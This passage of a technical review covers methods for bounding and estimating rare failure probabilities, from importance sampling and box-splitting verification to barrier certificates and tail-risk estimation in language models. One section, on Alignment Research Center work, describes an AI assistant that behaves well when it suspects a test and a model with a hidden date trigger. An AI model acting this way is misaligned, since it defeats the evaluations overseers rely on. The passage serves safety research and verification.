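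Arief and colleagues tested these methods on a two-dimensional problem with two separate failure regions and probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Splitting underestimated the probability by 30 to 40 percent. A simple version of the cross-entropy method, which tunes an importance sampler automatically, found only one region and underestimated the probability by about 50 percent, although its estimated error was usually below 5 percent. The size of the error depends on the size of the missed region. A factor of two would rarely matter for a safety threshold, but in the pipe example the error is a factor of 13.

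### Restoring a guarantee

Arief and colleagues address this by estimating the probability of a larger region that is certain to contain every failure. They assume a property called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if some combination of inputs causes a failure, making any of those inputs more extreme still causes one. So if the system survives a gust of 20 and a load of 50, it also survives every combination of a smaller gust and a smaller load. Each safe test therefore rules out failures in a box-shaped region of inputs, and the method treats everything outside these boxes as a possible failure.

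The edge of the resulting region has many corners, which makes importance sampling inefficient. So they train a neural network to separate safe inputs from failures, then shift its cut-off until everything it labels safe lies inside the cleared boxes. This keeps the bound valid even if the network is poor, though the bound will be looser. An optimiser then finds the most likely point in each part of the remaining region, and the importance sampler centres its runs on these points.

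The result is an upper bound on the true probability, up to a small relative error, at a chosen confidence level. The number of runs grows with a power of log(1/*p*), whereas in ordinary sampling it grows in proportion to 1/*p*. The theorem gives this rate of growth, not the exact number of runs needed for a given threshold. It also assumes normally distributed inputs, although the authors expect it to extend to mixtures of normal distributions and other distributions without heavy tails.

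In the two-dimensional problem, the bounds always contained the true value. Another test simulated a car following a human-driven vehicle for 60 seconds, with 15 random inputs for the leading driver's acceleration. The paper reports that checking whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary sampling. But it describes this problem only as close to monotonic, so the theorem does not strictly cover its most realistic example. The car's controller was also a standard formula for keeping a safe distance, much simpler than a large neural network. Monotonicity would be harder to defend for a language model, since there is no known natural ordering of prompts from mild to extreme.

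### Estimating tail risk inside neural networks

For large neural networks, some researchers seek a good estimate rather than a guarantee. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, considers an AI engineering assistant and a detector that flags catastrophic suggestions. Testers can search for inputs that lead the assistant to make flagged suggestions, then train it not to make them. The search may fail because such inputs are too rare, or because the assistant is deceptive and behaves well when it suspects a test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the network's internal structure, without having to find a bad input.

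The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain. Suppose the detector responds only when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it takes about 3 million runs instead of the roughly 10¹⁸ needed for direct sampling. But without independence, the best sound bound is the probability of the least likely condition, 10⁻⁶, which is a trillion times larger.

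A trained network can easily break such an assumption. One of the Alignment Research Center's methods works forward through the network, approximating the activations (the numbers inside the network) at each layer with a simple distribution. The Center considers this method fundamentally flawed and gives an example. The first layer computes a bit that is hard to predict, and the second computes the same bit again and checks that the two match. They always match, but the method treats them as independent and estimates the probability of a match as one half. If a catastrophe required the same one-in-a-million bit to appear in three places, the method would estimate its probability as 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻⁶.

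The Center accepts that accurate estimates are NP-hard in general. It hopes that rough ones will be enough, because a deceptive system that occasionally mistakes a test for a real opportunity should fail far more often than a benign one. Its current goal is an estimator that uses a network's structure and is at least as accurate as random sampling given the same computing time. Matching sampling's accuracy would not be enough for tiny probabilities. With *n* runs, sampling's typical error is about √(*p*/*n*), so for *p* = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 runs it is 10⁻⁵, ten times the probability. The Center expects its methods to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure, but its 2025 results mainly concerned networks with random weights.

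### Experiments on language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be a model's top prediction on random inputs from a given distribution. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and the researchers measured them by running about 4.3 billion inputs through each model. Even that many runs would produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

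Two of the four methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. One of these, QLD, splits each activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. Importance sampling performed best, and both approaches performed better than ordinary sampling.

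Wu and Hilton don't expect search to work in every case. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to find an input that produces a chosen output. If a model failed only on inputs with one particular SHA-256 value, no search would find such an input. Someone who understood the model could still estimate the probability of failure as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function's output as random.

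Later work on the same benchmark casts doubt on this result. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, because it found no input that produced them. A false zero is the worst possible error when checking a safety threshold. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real deployment.

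Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the text. Their estimates were usually closer to the true probability than QLD's, which tended to be too high, especially for the rarest events. QLD scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A cautious auditor might therefore prefer QLD, but its overestimates come from a faulty independence assumption, which isn't guaranteed to err in the safe direction every time. The splitting method also produced some severe underestimates, because the distribution fitted to the activations had the wrong tails.

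Jones and colleagues study complete answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They submit each test prompt repeatedly to estimate its probability of producing a harmful answer. They then use the highest of these probabilities and extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast how likely the worst prompt from a much larger number of users is to produce one. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as in the test. The method assumes that the trend in the test prompts continues, so the forecast would not account for a trigger phrase unlike anything in the test set.

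In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's randomly varying answers to a single prompt are harmful. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. The weights are easy to calculate because a language model gives a probability for every token it might write next. This method takes far fewer samples than querying the original model. But, as in the pipe example, the estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does produce.

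### Testing in the physical world

The zero-failure bound also applies to physical tests, but these are much slower than simulations. If a simulated tank filling takes a minute, 1,000 computers can complete 3 million of them in about two days. A simulation can also make failures more common and then correct the result with weights, whereas a real-world tester usually has to wait for failures to happen. However, a bound obtained from simulation applies to the simulator, which may not match the real system.

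Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, argued in 1993 that testing could not establish the failure rates that aviation demands of life-critical software. Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 percent confidence requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because that requires the programs to fail independently, which is just as hard to establish by testing.

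Software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics, which updates prior beliefs with evidence. If a tester starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* failure-free hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A thousand hours without a failure give only a 50 percent chance of a thousand more. A short test can support a claim of one failure in a billion hours only if the tester already had strong reasons to believe it.

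The target for cars is less demanding, but testing whether they meet it still takes a lot of driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the death rate for human driving in the United States, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, as a benchmark for self-driving cars. To show at 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the developer changes the software in a way that could affect safety.

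### Randomised traces as certificates

A developer could record every run of a simulation and give the record to a regulator. Dalrymple is considering such records as certificates, in case AI systems cannot find enough conventional proofs. The record, or trace, would come from a randomised algorithm that is verifiably correct either in the limit of unlimited computing time or to within a stated error at a stated confidence level. Only the second kind of guarantee gives a figure that a regulator could compare with a threshold when the computation stops.

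A checker would confirm that each step follows the algorithm and that the random numbers came from a public random beacon, a service that regularly publishes numbers nobody can predict or control. Suppose the true failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the limit. A test of 3 million runs would show no failures about once in 400 attempts, so a developer who could choose the random numbers could repeat the test in private until it passed. To prevent this, the developer must commit to the system, the world model and the number of runs before the beacon publishes the numbers. The regulator must also count every attempt, because the developer could otherwise wait for the next set of numbers and try again.

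Checking a trace can take much longer than checking a short proof. The obvious way to check a trace of 29 million simulations is to run them all again. Spot checks save time but make it easier to hide failures. If a developer has altered the records of six failed runs, a regulator who repeats a random 1 percent of the runs has only about a 6 percent chance of finding one. More efficient algorithms, such as Tan and colleagues' certified counting, leave less to check. A beacon could supply the random bits for certified counting.

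Accepting traces would change the programme's guarantee. Dalrymple's original plan called for sound bounds. The revised thesis also allows estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, provided developers combine them with adversarial training, which includes a search for the worst cases.

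## Why bounds loosen as the number of variables grows

The zero-failure bound takes the same number of runs however many uncertain quantities a model has. A sound bound, however, has to cover every combination of values those quantities can take, so each extra variable can multiply the work. If a verifier stops early, its bound is still correct but looser.

### Splitting the input space into boxes

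Suppose a model has *d* uncertain inputs, such as temperatures and pressures, that determine everything else in the model. For simplicity, assume the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The possible inputs then fill a unit cube in *d* dimensions, and the probability of any region is its volume.

The verifier divides the cube into boxes. It marks a box safe if it can prove that no point in the box causes a failure, unsafe if it can prove that every point does, and undecided otherwise. The sound upper bound is the total probability of the unsafe and undecided boxes. A box remains undecided if the failure boundary, the surface between safe and failing inputs, passes through it, or if the verifier's analysis is too imprecise to prove either case.

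*Probabilistic Output Analyses for Deterministic Programs* shows that this method works with any existing analysis that gives a range certain to contain a program's outputs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) apply the method to neural networks in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Their algorithm starts with one box covering all inputs and a bound of 1. At each step it takes the most probable undecided boxes, lowers the bound by the probability of each box it proves safe, and splits the boxes it can't settle. The bound is sound at every step, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound falls below the threshold.

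Tiny thresholds also make rounding errors important. In single-precision arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a few dozen rounding errors in the same direction could shift the bound by one in a million. Boetius and colleagues assume exact arithmetic in their proofs, although they say their method could be extended to handle rounding.

### Thin failure regions

Suppose two machines share a power supply, and each starts at a random moment within the same hour. The supply fails if they start within 0.18 milliseconds of each other, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁷. On a square whose axes are the two start times, the failures form a thin strip along the diagonal. If the verifier cuts each axis into *m* equal slices, the strip passes through all *m* boxes on the diagonal. Each box has probability 1/*m*², and the upper bound has to count all of them, so it is at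 least 1/*m*. Getting the bound down to one in a million takes at least a million slices per axis.

Bárány and Frankl (2020), in *Cells in the box and a hyperplane*, proved that a flat surface in *d* dimensions crosses at most about *V* × *m*ᵈ⁻¹ of the *m*ᵈ boxes, whatever its angle. The constant *V* is 2 in two dimensions, 9/4 in three and only about 14 in 100. The undecided boxes therefore have a total probability of at most about *V*/*m*. Ignoring the constant, reducing this to 10⁻⁶ for a slanted surface across the cube requires dividing each axis into a million slices, which leaves about 10⁶⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ boxes on the boundary. That is a million boxes with two variables, 10¹² with three and 10⁵⁴ with ten.

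Adaptive splitting spends less time on boxes far from the failure boundary. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version for models that take a lot of computation to run. The system fails when some output exceeds a limit, and the verifier knows how fast that output can change as the inputs change. The verifier runs the model at the centre of a cube. If the output there is too far from the limit to reach it anywhere else in the cube, that single run shows whether the whole cube is safe or failing. Otherwise the verifier splits the cube into 2ᵈ smaller ones, where d is the number of variables, and repeats the process. With a million slices per axis and three variables, this reduces the work from 10¹⁸ boxes to around 10¹².

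For a system with *d* variables, where *d* is at least two, Bernard and colleagues proved that the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks at least as fast as 1 divided by the (*d* − 1)th root of the number of runs. They also proved that no algorithm relying on the same assumptions can improve on this rate in general. The difficulty arises, for example, in a system that never fails but whose output just reaches the limit all along one face of the cube. Any set of test points misses many small cubes along that face. Raising the output slightly inside those cubes would create failures without changing the output at any test point, so a sound bound must allow for them. With one variable, the boundary is usually a few points, and the gap shrinks exponentially.

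Adaptive splitting requires a proven limit on how fast the output can change. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) describes this limit as difficult to find in general, although methods exist for neural networks. If the assumed limit is too low, the bound may be wrong, and if it's too high, boxes stay undecided for longer than necessary. The method also slows down when the output stays close to the failure threshold over a large region.

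### Failure regions in a corner

The number of boxes depends on the shape of the failure region as well as the number of variables. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes a method that splits the space into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. The method produces estimates rather than sound bounds, and its convergence rate depends strongly on the number of variables. But refinement is fast when only a small part of the failure region's boundary lies in a high-probability region.

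Suppose a system has *d* components, each with a random spare capacity between 0 and 1, and fails if their total is below *s*. When *s* is at most 1, the failures fill a simplex in one corner of the unit cube, with volume *s*ᵈ/*d*!. The smallest box around it has sides of length *s* and volume *s*ᵈ, so a verifier that uses only this box overestimates the failure probability by a factor of *d*!.

In the table, the true probability is 10⁻⁷ and the threshold is 10⁻⁶, so the looseness ratio can be up to 10. The table also shows how finely the verifier must divide the enclosing box to meet the threshold, and how many of the smaller boxes contain failures and so count towards the bound.

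| Variables | Bound from one box | Slices per side needed to pass | Boxes in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 17 | 5.3 million |
| 20 | 1 | 22 | 6 × 10²⁰ |

With two variables, enclosing the failure region in one box keeps the bound within the threshold, but with five the bound is 12 times the threshold. With ten, the failure region has a probability of only one in ten million but spans 90 percent of each axis, so the enclosing box fills over a third of the cube. With 20, the smallest enclosing box is the whole cube, so the bound is trivially 1.

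As long as *s* is at most 1, cutting each side of the enclosing box into *m* slices gives a looseness ratio of

(1 + 1/*m*) × (1 + 2/*m*) × … × (1 + (*d* − 1)/*m*).

With ten variables and 17 slices, the ratio is 9.6, just within the permitted limit. A computer can easily process the 5.3 million boxes this requires, whereas the thin region with ten variables would need about 10⁵⁴ boxes. A tenfold safety margin therefore makes the ten-variable corner manageable, but it isn't enough for 20 variables.

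This system also has the monotonicity that Arief and colleagues' method assumes, because reducing any component's spare capacity can only make failure more likely. Bousquet's experiments used monotonicity to bound a failure probability of 5 in 10,000. After 200 steps, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was about 0.05 times the true probability with two variables, 2.6 times with three and 9 times with four. With four variables, the gap was only 2.5 times the true probability when that probability was 5 in 100. Because the relative gap grew as failures became rarer, a threshold of one in a million would probably be harder still.

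### Losing track of correlations

A verifier can also be unable to prove that a box contains no failures, even when it contains none. The simplest way to check a box is interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity with a range and calculates the range of the result. It does not track which values occur together.

Suppose water flows into a tank at a random rate *x* between 0 and 1, and a controller sets the outflow *y* equal to *x*. The net inflow *x* − *y* is always 0. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each rate, so it puts the net inflow between −1 and 1. If the tank overflows when the net inflow exceeds 0.001, the verifier's upper bound on the probability of overflow is 1, although the true probability is 0.

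Splitting the range of *x* into *m* slices narrows the calculated net inflow to between −1/*m* and 1/*m*. The probability bound stays at 1 until *m* reaches 1,000, then drops straight to 0. If ten such tanks drain into a basin that overflows when their combined net inflow exceeds 0.001, the errors add up. The verifier then needs 10,000 slices for each of the ten inflow rates, or 10⁴⁰ boxes. Until then every box is undecided, so adaptive splitting doesn't help.

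Linear relaxation often avoids this problem. For each quantity, the verifier keeps two linear functions of the original inputs, one never above the quantity and one never below it, instead of a range of numbers. In the tank example, it records that *y* equals *x* and calculates a net inflow of exactly 0 without any splitting. Boetius and colleagues check their boxes with CROWN, a method of this kind.

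Curved relationships still cause some error. If *y* is *x*² and *x* lies between 0.9 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range for *y* 0.19 wide, whereas two parallel lines can enclose the curve with a gap of only 0.0025. Halving the range of *x* cuts this gap to a quarter. But the errors can build up over many layers of a network, and if the ranges are wide, the linear functions may give bounds little tighter than the intervals do.

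When the inputs are correlated, the probability of a box may no longer have a simple formula. For normally distributed inputs, Boetius and colleagues write the correlated variables as linear combinations of independent ones and treat those combinations as an extra first layer of the network. The probability of each box is then a product of one-variable probabilities.

### Pieces with slanted sides

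Even a perfect analysis can't decide a box that the boundary crosses, so the verifier counts the whole box as a failure. It could instead use the linear functions to divide the box along a slanted plane and count only the part that might fail. With *m* slices per axis, the uncertain layer along a smooth boundary would then be about 1/*m*² thick instead of 1/*m*, so around 1,000 slices per axis could be enough for a gap of one in a million. With ten variables, this reduces the number of boundary boxes from 10⁵⁴ to about 10²⁷, which is still far too many to check.

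If the boundary is flat, the verifier can calculate the volume on one side exactly, without splitting. The standard formula has one term for each corner of the cube, so there are 1,024 terms with ten variables and about 10³⁰ with 100. More complicated polytopes can be harder, and computing exact volume is #P-hard in general.

Many neural networks consist of units that calculate a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Once the sign of every sum is fixed, the whole network is linear, so *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on these signs instead of on the inputs. When every sign in a branch is known, the upper and lower bounds for that branch are equal, and the paper proves that the algorithm finishes in finite time. But *k* units with uncertain signs can have up to 2ᵏ combinations, so this could still take impractically long. Boetius and colleagues prove that their bounds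 converge on the true probability if the boundary has probability zero, but their theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

### Symmetry and irrelevant variables

The ten components in the spare-capacity example are interchangeable, so the verifier needs to check only one box from each group of boxes that differ only in the order of the components. This reduces the 5.3 million boxes in the table to 870, each weighted by the number of boxes in its group. The shortcut requires the components to have the same probability distribution and the same effect on the system. If one has a different failure mode, the verifier can still use the symmetry among the other nine.

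A model can also have many variables but a failure condition that depends on only a few combinations of them. In the same example, failure depends only on the total spare capacity, so someone who knows the distribution of that total can solve the problem in one dimension. The size of a neural network doesn't directly determine the dimension either. A network with millions of parameters but five random inputs is a five-dimensional problem, though a larger network usually takes longer to analyse and may have a more complicated boundary.

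A verifier can simplify a calculation by leaving out variables that have little effect, but even their small effects can make the bound too loose. Suppose two inputs mostly determine an output, and the remaining thousand can together change it by at most 0.01. The verifier must then allow for a possible failure whenever the two main inputs bring the output within 0.01 of the failure limit. If the output is spread evenly between 0 and 1, these cases alone add about 0.01 to the bound, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold. The simplification works only if outputs that close to the limit are very rare. Bousquet warns that common methods for reducing the number of variables introduce an error that is difficult to quantify. Dividing a system into parts can also leave fewer variables in each calculation, but the verifier then has to combine the results.

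### Variables without limits

A normally distributed variable has no maximum, so no finite grid covers all its values. The verifier can cut off the extremes and count everything beyond the cut as a failure. With ten such variables and a total tail probability of 10⁻⁷, it can cut each one at about 5.7 standard deviations from its mean. With a thousand variables, the cut only has to move to about 6.5. The variables don't have to be independent, because the verifier adds up the tail probabilities.

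Distributions with heavy tails require a much wider range to be covered. If the chance of exceeding *c* falls only as 1/*c*, a tail probability of 10⁻⁸ requires a cut-off at 100 million. Boetius and colleagues' algorithm roughly doubles the cut-off at each split, so it can cover this range in about 27 splits. It must still analyse the model's behaviour over the whole range, and the tail probability is only as reliable as the distribution the modeller chose.

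Sometimes the number of variables has no limit. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, give the example of a lost pedestrian who takes steps of random length and direction until reaching home. Their tool, GuBPI, calculates sound bounds for programs like this by splitting the range of every random draw into intervals. They say it generally performs poorly on high-dimensional models, partly because the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially.

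A verifier can cap the number of draws it analyzes by counting every longer run as a failure. If each draw ends the run with probability at least one half, the probability of a run exceeding 24 draws is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. That leaves most of a one-in-a-million allowance for the shorter runs, but those can still contain up to 24 variables.

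## Why bounds loosen over long time horizons

A system that draws one random number per step has a hundred random inputs after a hundred steps, already far too many to split into boxes. Verifiers can instead track the system's state, such as the liquid level in a tank, because in most models the past affects the future only through the current state. But they usually have to allow for a small error at every step, and over a long run these allowances can add up to more than one in a million.

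### A system with a known answer

Take a system with one state variable, *x*. Each step halves *x* and adds a new draw *w* of standard normal noise:

*x*′ = 0.5*x* + *w*.

The system starts at 0 and fails if |*x*| reaches 10 within 100 steps. At every step *x* is a sum of normal draws, so it has a normal distribution. Its variance is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, so 10 is about 8.7 standard deviations from the mean. The probability of being that far out at any given step is less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the failure probability over 100 steps is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. A bound could be two billion times too high and still be below one in a million.

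This calculation relies on the system being linear and the noise being normal. Verifiers also need methods for systems without those properties.

### Errors that add up in a finite model

One approach divides the possible states into cells. *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) describes how this turns a continuous process into a finite Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each cell to every other in one step. The table assigns the same probabilities to all states in a cell, although their true probabilities differ slightly.

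If an approximation can change the probability of failure by up to *e* in one step, it can change it by up to *Te* over *T* steps. Tkachev and Abate (2012) note in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* that the explicit error bounds for such approximations grow linearly with the horizon. To keep the total error within one in a million over a million steps, the error per step can be at most 10⁻¹². Errors in the world model can add up in the same way.

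In the example, suppose the verifier uses cells of width *h* and represents each by its midpoint. The true state can be *h*/2 away from the midpoint, which shifts the mean of the next state by up to *h*/4. Shifting a standard normal distribution by *d* changes the probability of an event by at most about 0.4*d*, so the error per step is up to 0.1*h*. Keeping the total error below 10⁻⁶ over 100 steps requires cells of width 10⁻⁷, which means 200 million cells between −10 and 10. With two such variables, the verifier would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ cells.

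Interval abstraction, which assumes the worst case within each cell, needs far fewer cells here. Suppose the verifier groups states by their distance from zero, in 100 cells of width 0.1. It assumes the system is always at the riskiest state in its cell, the one farthest from zero. This shifts the assumed state outwards by up to 0.1 at every step, but the system also halves the effect of earlier shifts. When the verifier checks for failure, the assumed state is therefore at most 0.1 too far out. The bound is the probability of reaching 9.9 instead of 10, which is about 10⁻¹⁵. In a system that didn't shrink earlier shifts, a hundred of them could add up to the entire distance to the failure limit.

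### Barrier certificates

Another approach avoids the grid. The verifier looks for a function *B* that gives every state a non-negative danger score, with a score of at least *L* for every failed state. It then proves that from any safe state the expected score rises by at most *c* in one step. The probability of failure within *T* steps is then at most

(*B*(start) + *cT*) / *L*.

The proof adds *c* to the score for every step that remains. This adjusted score starts at *B*(start) + *cT*, and its expected value never rises. If the process is stopped at the first failure, the adjusted score there is at least *L*. The probability of failure multiplied by *L* therefore can't exceed *B*(start) + *cT*.

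Researchers call *B* a barrier certificate. A function whose expected value can rise by at most *c* per step is a c-martingale. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses this condition to obtain finite-horizon bounds. A checker only has to confirm the condition for a single step, however long the horizon. *B* is often a polynomial but can also be a trained neural network.

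In the example, a natural first choice is *B* = *x*². Failed states then score at least 100. The expected next score is 0.25*x*² + 1, which exceeds the current score by at most 1, so *c* = 1. The bound is (0 + 100)/100 = 1, which is vacuous.

Now try *B* = exp(*x*²/4). The expected next score is √2 × exp(*x*²/8), which exceeds the current score by at most √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The starting score is 1 and the failure score is e²⁵, or 7.2 × 10¹⁰. The bound is

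(1 + 0.414 × 100) / (7.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This bound is at least a million times the true probability but still less than a thousandth of the threshold. The table compares these two bounds with alternatives for the same system.

| Method | Bound over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| *B* = *x*² | 1 |
| *B* = *x*², using the fact that the system shrinks *x* | 0.63 |
| *B* = *x*⁴ | 0.036 |
| Noise stays below 5 at every step | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
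| *B* = *x*²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *B* = exp(*x*²/4) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *B* = exp(0.35*x*²) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Exact distribution at each step, added up | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The 0.63 comes from an established formula, which Chen, Li and Yin (2025) derive in a new way in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*. The bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵ treats the noise as if it had a hard limit. If every draw is below 5 in size, |*x*| stays below 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10, and the chance that a normal draw exceeds 5 in size is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) warn in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* that this approach can be too conservative over long periods. It assumes all the shocks push in the same direction at full strength, which almost never happens.

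The choice of function also determines how long the guarantee lasts. The certificate exp(*x*²/4) meets the one-in-a-million threshold for about 170,000 steps, and exp(0.35*x*²) for about 640 million. Both bounds start very low but still grow in proportion to time.

### Light and heavy tails

The exponential certificates work because large values of normal noise are extremely rare. Liu and colleagues use a broader class called sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. This class includes all bounded noise with mean zero, such as uniform noise centered at zero.

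Two methods can bound how far noise pushes a system off course. The first uses only the average squared deviation, and its bound grows as √(1/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of exceeding the bound. The second uses the sub-Gaussian property, and its bound grows only as √log(1/δ). For the example system at a single step, with δ equal to one in a million, the first method bounds |*x*| by about 1,155 and the second by about 6.2.

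For sub-exponential noise, which can have somewhat heavier tails than sub-Gaussian noise, *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (2026) shows that the required distance grows as log(1/δ). Lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a million increases the distance by a factor of about 1.4 for sub-Gaussian noise and up to 2 for sub-exponential noise. If the verifier knows only the variance, the factor is about 32.

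Sometimes the variance really is all that anyone knows. Suppose the noise in the example is 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal probability. It has mean 0 and variance 1, like the normal noise, but the system fails at the first shock. The probability of failure within 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

This equals the improved bound for *x*². No method that uses only the mean and variance can give a smaller bound, because the bound must also hold in this case. Certifying a risk of one in a million over 100 steps with the basic *x*² certificate would require a failure limit of 10,000 instead of 10.

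Heavy-tailed noise can also make the true risk too high. One example is Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional extreme values, rescaled to have variance 1. A single draw exceeds 10 in size about once in 2,400 times, so the system has at least a 4 percent chance of failing within 100 steps. The failure limit would have to be at least 350 before any method could certify a risk of one in a million.

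For this noise, the expected value of exp(*x*²/4) is infinite, so no value of *c* works. The same is true of *x*⁴ and every higher power of *x*. The verifier can cap the score at *L*, which makes its expected value finite, but the chance of one huge shock accounts for most of the resulting bound. Capping helps when huge shocks are rare enough. For example, if the noise is normal except for a one-in-a-billion chance per step of a shock of any size, the verifier can count every such shock as a failure. Over 100 steps, this adds only 10⁻⁷ to the bound.

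### Recent work on tighter certificates

Chen and colleagues explain why barrier certificates are loose by comparing them with dynamic programming, which calculates the exact failure probability by working backwards. At the final step, a failed state has a value of 1 and a safe state has a value of 0. At each earlier step, the value of a safe state is the average value of the states that might follow it. A barrier certificate is a simpler function that stays above these exact values. The exact values are usually impractical to calculate in high dimensions, but using any simpler function makes the bound somewhat looser.

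Older certificate conditions constrain failed states more than the proof requires. In one test system, which fails within 50 steps with probability 0.23, relaxing these conditions gave tighter bounds than the standard c-martingale method. In the other, a random walk, it made no difference because the older bounds were already tight. These tests don't show how much the change would help at failure probabilities near one in a million.

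*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a polynomial certificate exists whenever the system meets its safety requirement with some margin. The theorem covers continuous-time systems over a finite horizon, with noise acting in every direction and a sufficiently smooth boundary between safe and unsafe states.

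Finding that polynomial may still be hard. In the example, *x*¹² gives a bound of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high, while *x*²⁰ gives one that is low enough. A general polynomial of degree 20 in ten variables has about 30 million coefficients.

*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) could help to explain failed checks. It gives conditions for an upper bound on the probability that a discrete-time system stays safe, which is equivalent to a lower bound on the risk.

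A controller also rarely knows its exact state. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) bounds the risk by adding the probability that the estimated safety margin falls below a chosen buffer to the probability that the margin looks sufficient but the estimate is wrong enough to hide a failure. A larger buffer increases the first probability and reduces the second. A large initial margin reduces the first probability exponentially, but a long horizon increases it.

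### Guarantees that last for ever

If the expected danger score never rises, *c* is 0 and the bound is *B*(start)/*L*, however long the system runs. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) traces this use of barrier certificates to Ville's inequality, a classical result about processes whose expected value never rises. But the condition is demanding because, according to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), it requires the noise to vanish at the system's resting point.

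One of Chen and colleagues' test systems has this property. Each step multiplies *x* by *w* − 0.5, where *w* is uniform between −1 and 1, and the system fails if |*x*| exceeds 1. At *x* = 0 the noise has no effect. The expected value of *x*² falls to 58 percent of its current value at each step, so from a starting point *x*₀ the probability of ever failing is at most *x*₀². Keeping this bound below one in a million requires a start within 0.001 of zero. The expected value of |*x*|⁵ also falls at each step, to 95 percent of its current value, so |*x*|⁵ can serve as a certificate too, and a start within 0.063 of zero is then enough.

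If the noise never vanishes, a guarantee over an infinite time horizon requires an absorbing set, a region that the system can enter but never leave. Tkachev and Abate prove that if the dynamics are continuous and the safe region is closed and bounded but contains no absorbing set, the system eventually leaves the safe region with probability 1, wherever it starts. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches the same conclusion for systems with a controller, showing that no control policy can prevent eventual failure without such a set.

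In the original example, if the noise never exceeds 4.9 in size, a system that starts with |*x*| at most 9.8 stays there forever, because half of 9.8 plus 4.9 is 9.8. If the noise can take any value up to 5.1 in size, a run of shocks in one direction will eventually be long enough to take |*x*| past 10. With normal noise, failure is also certain eventually, but its probability stays below one in a million for about 200 billion steps, or more than 6,000 years at one step per second. A proof that a system eventually fails is therefore little help in judging its safety during a normal lifetime.

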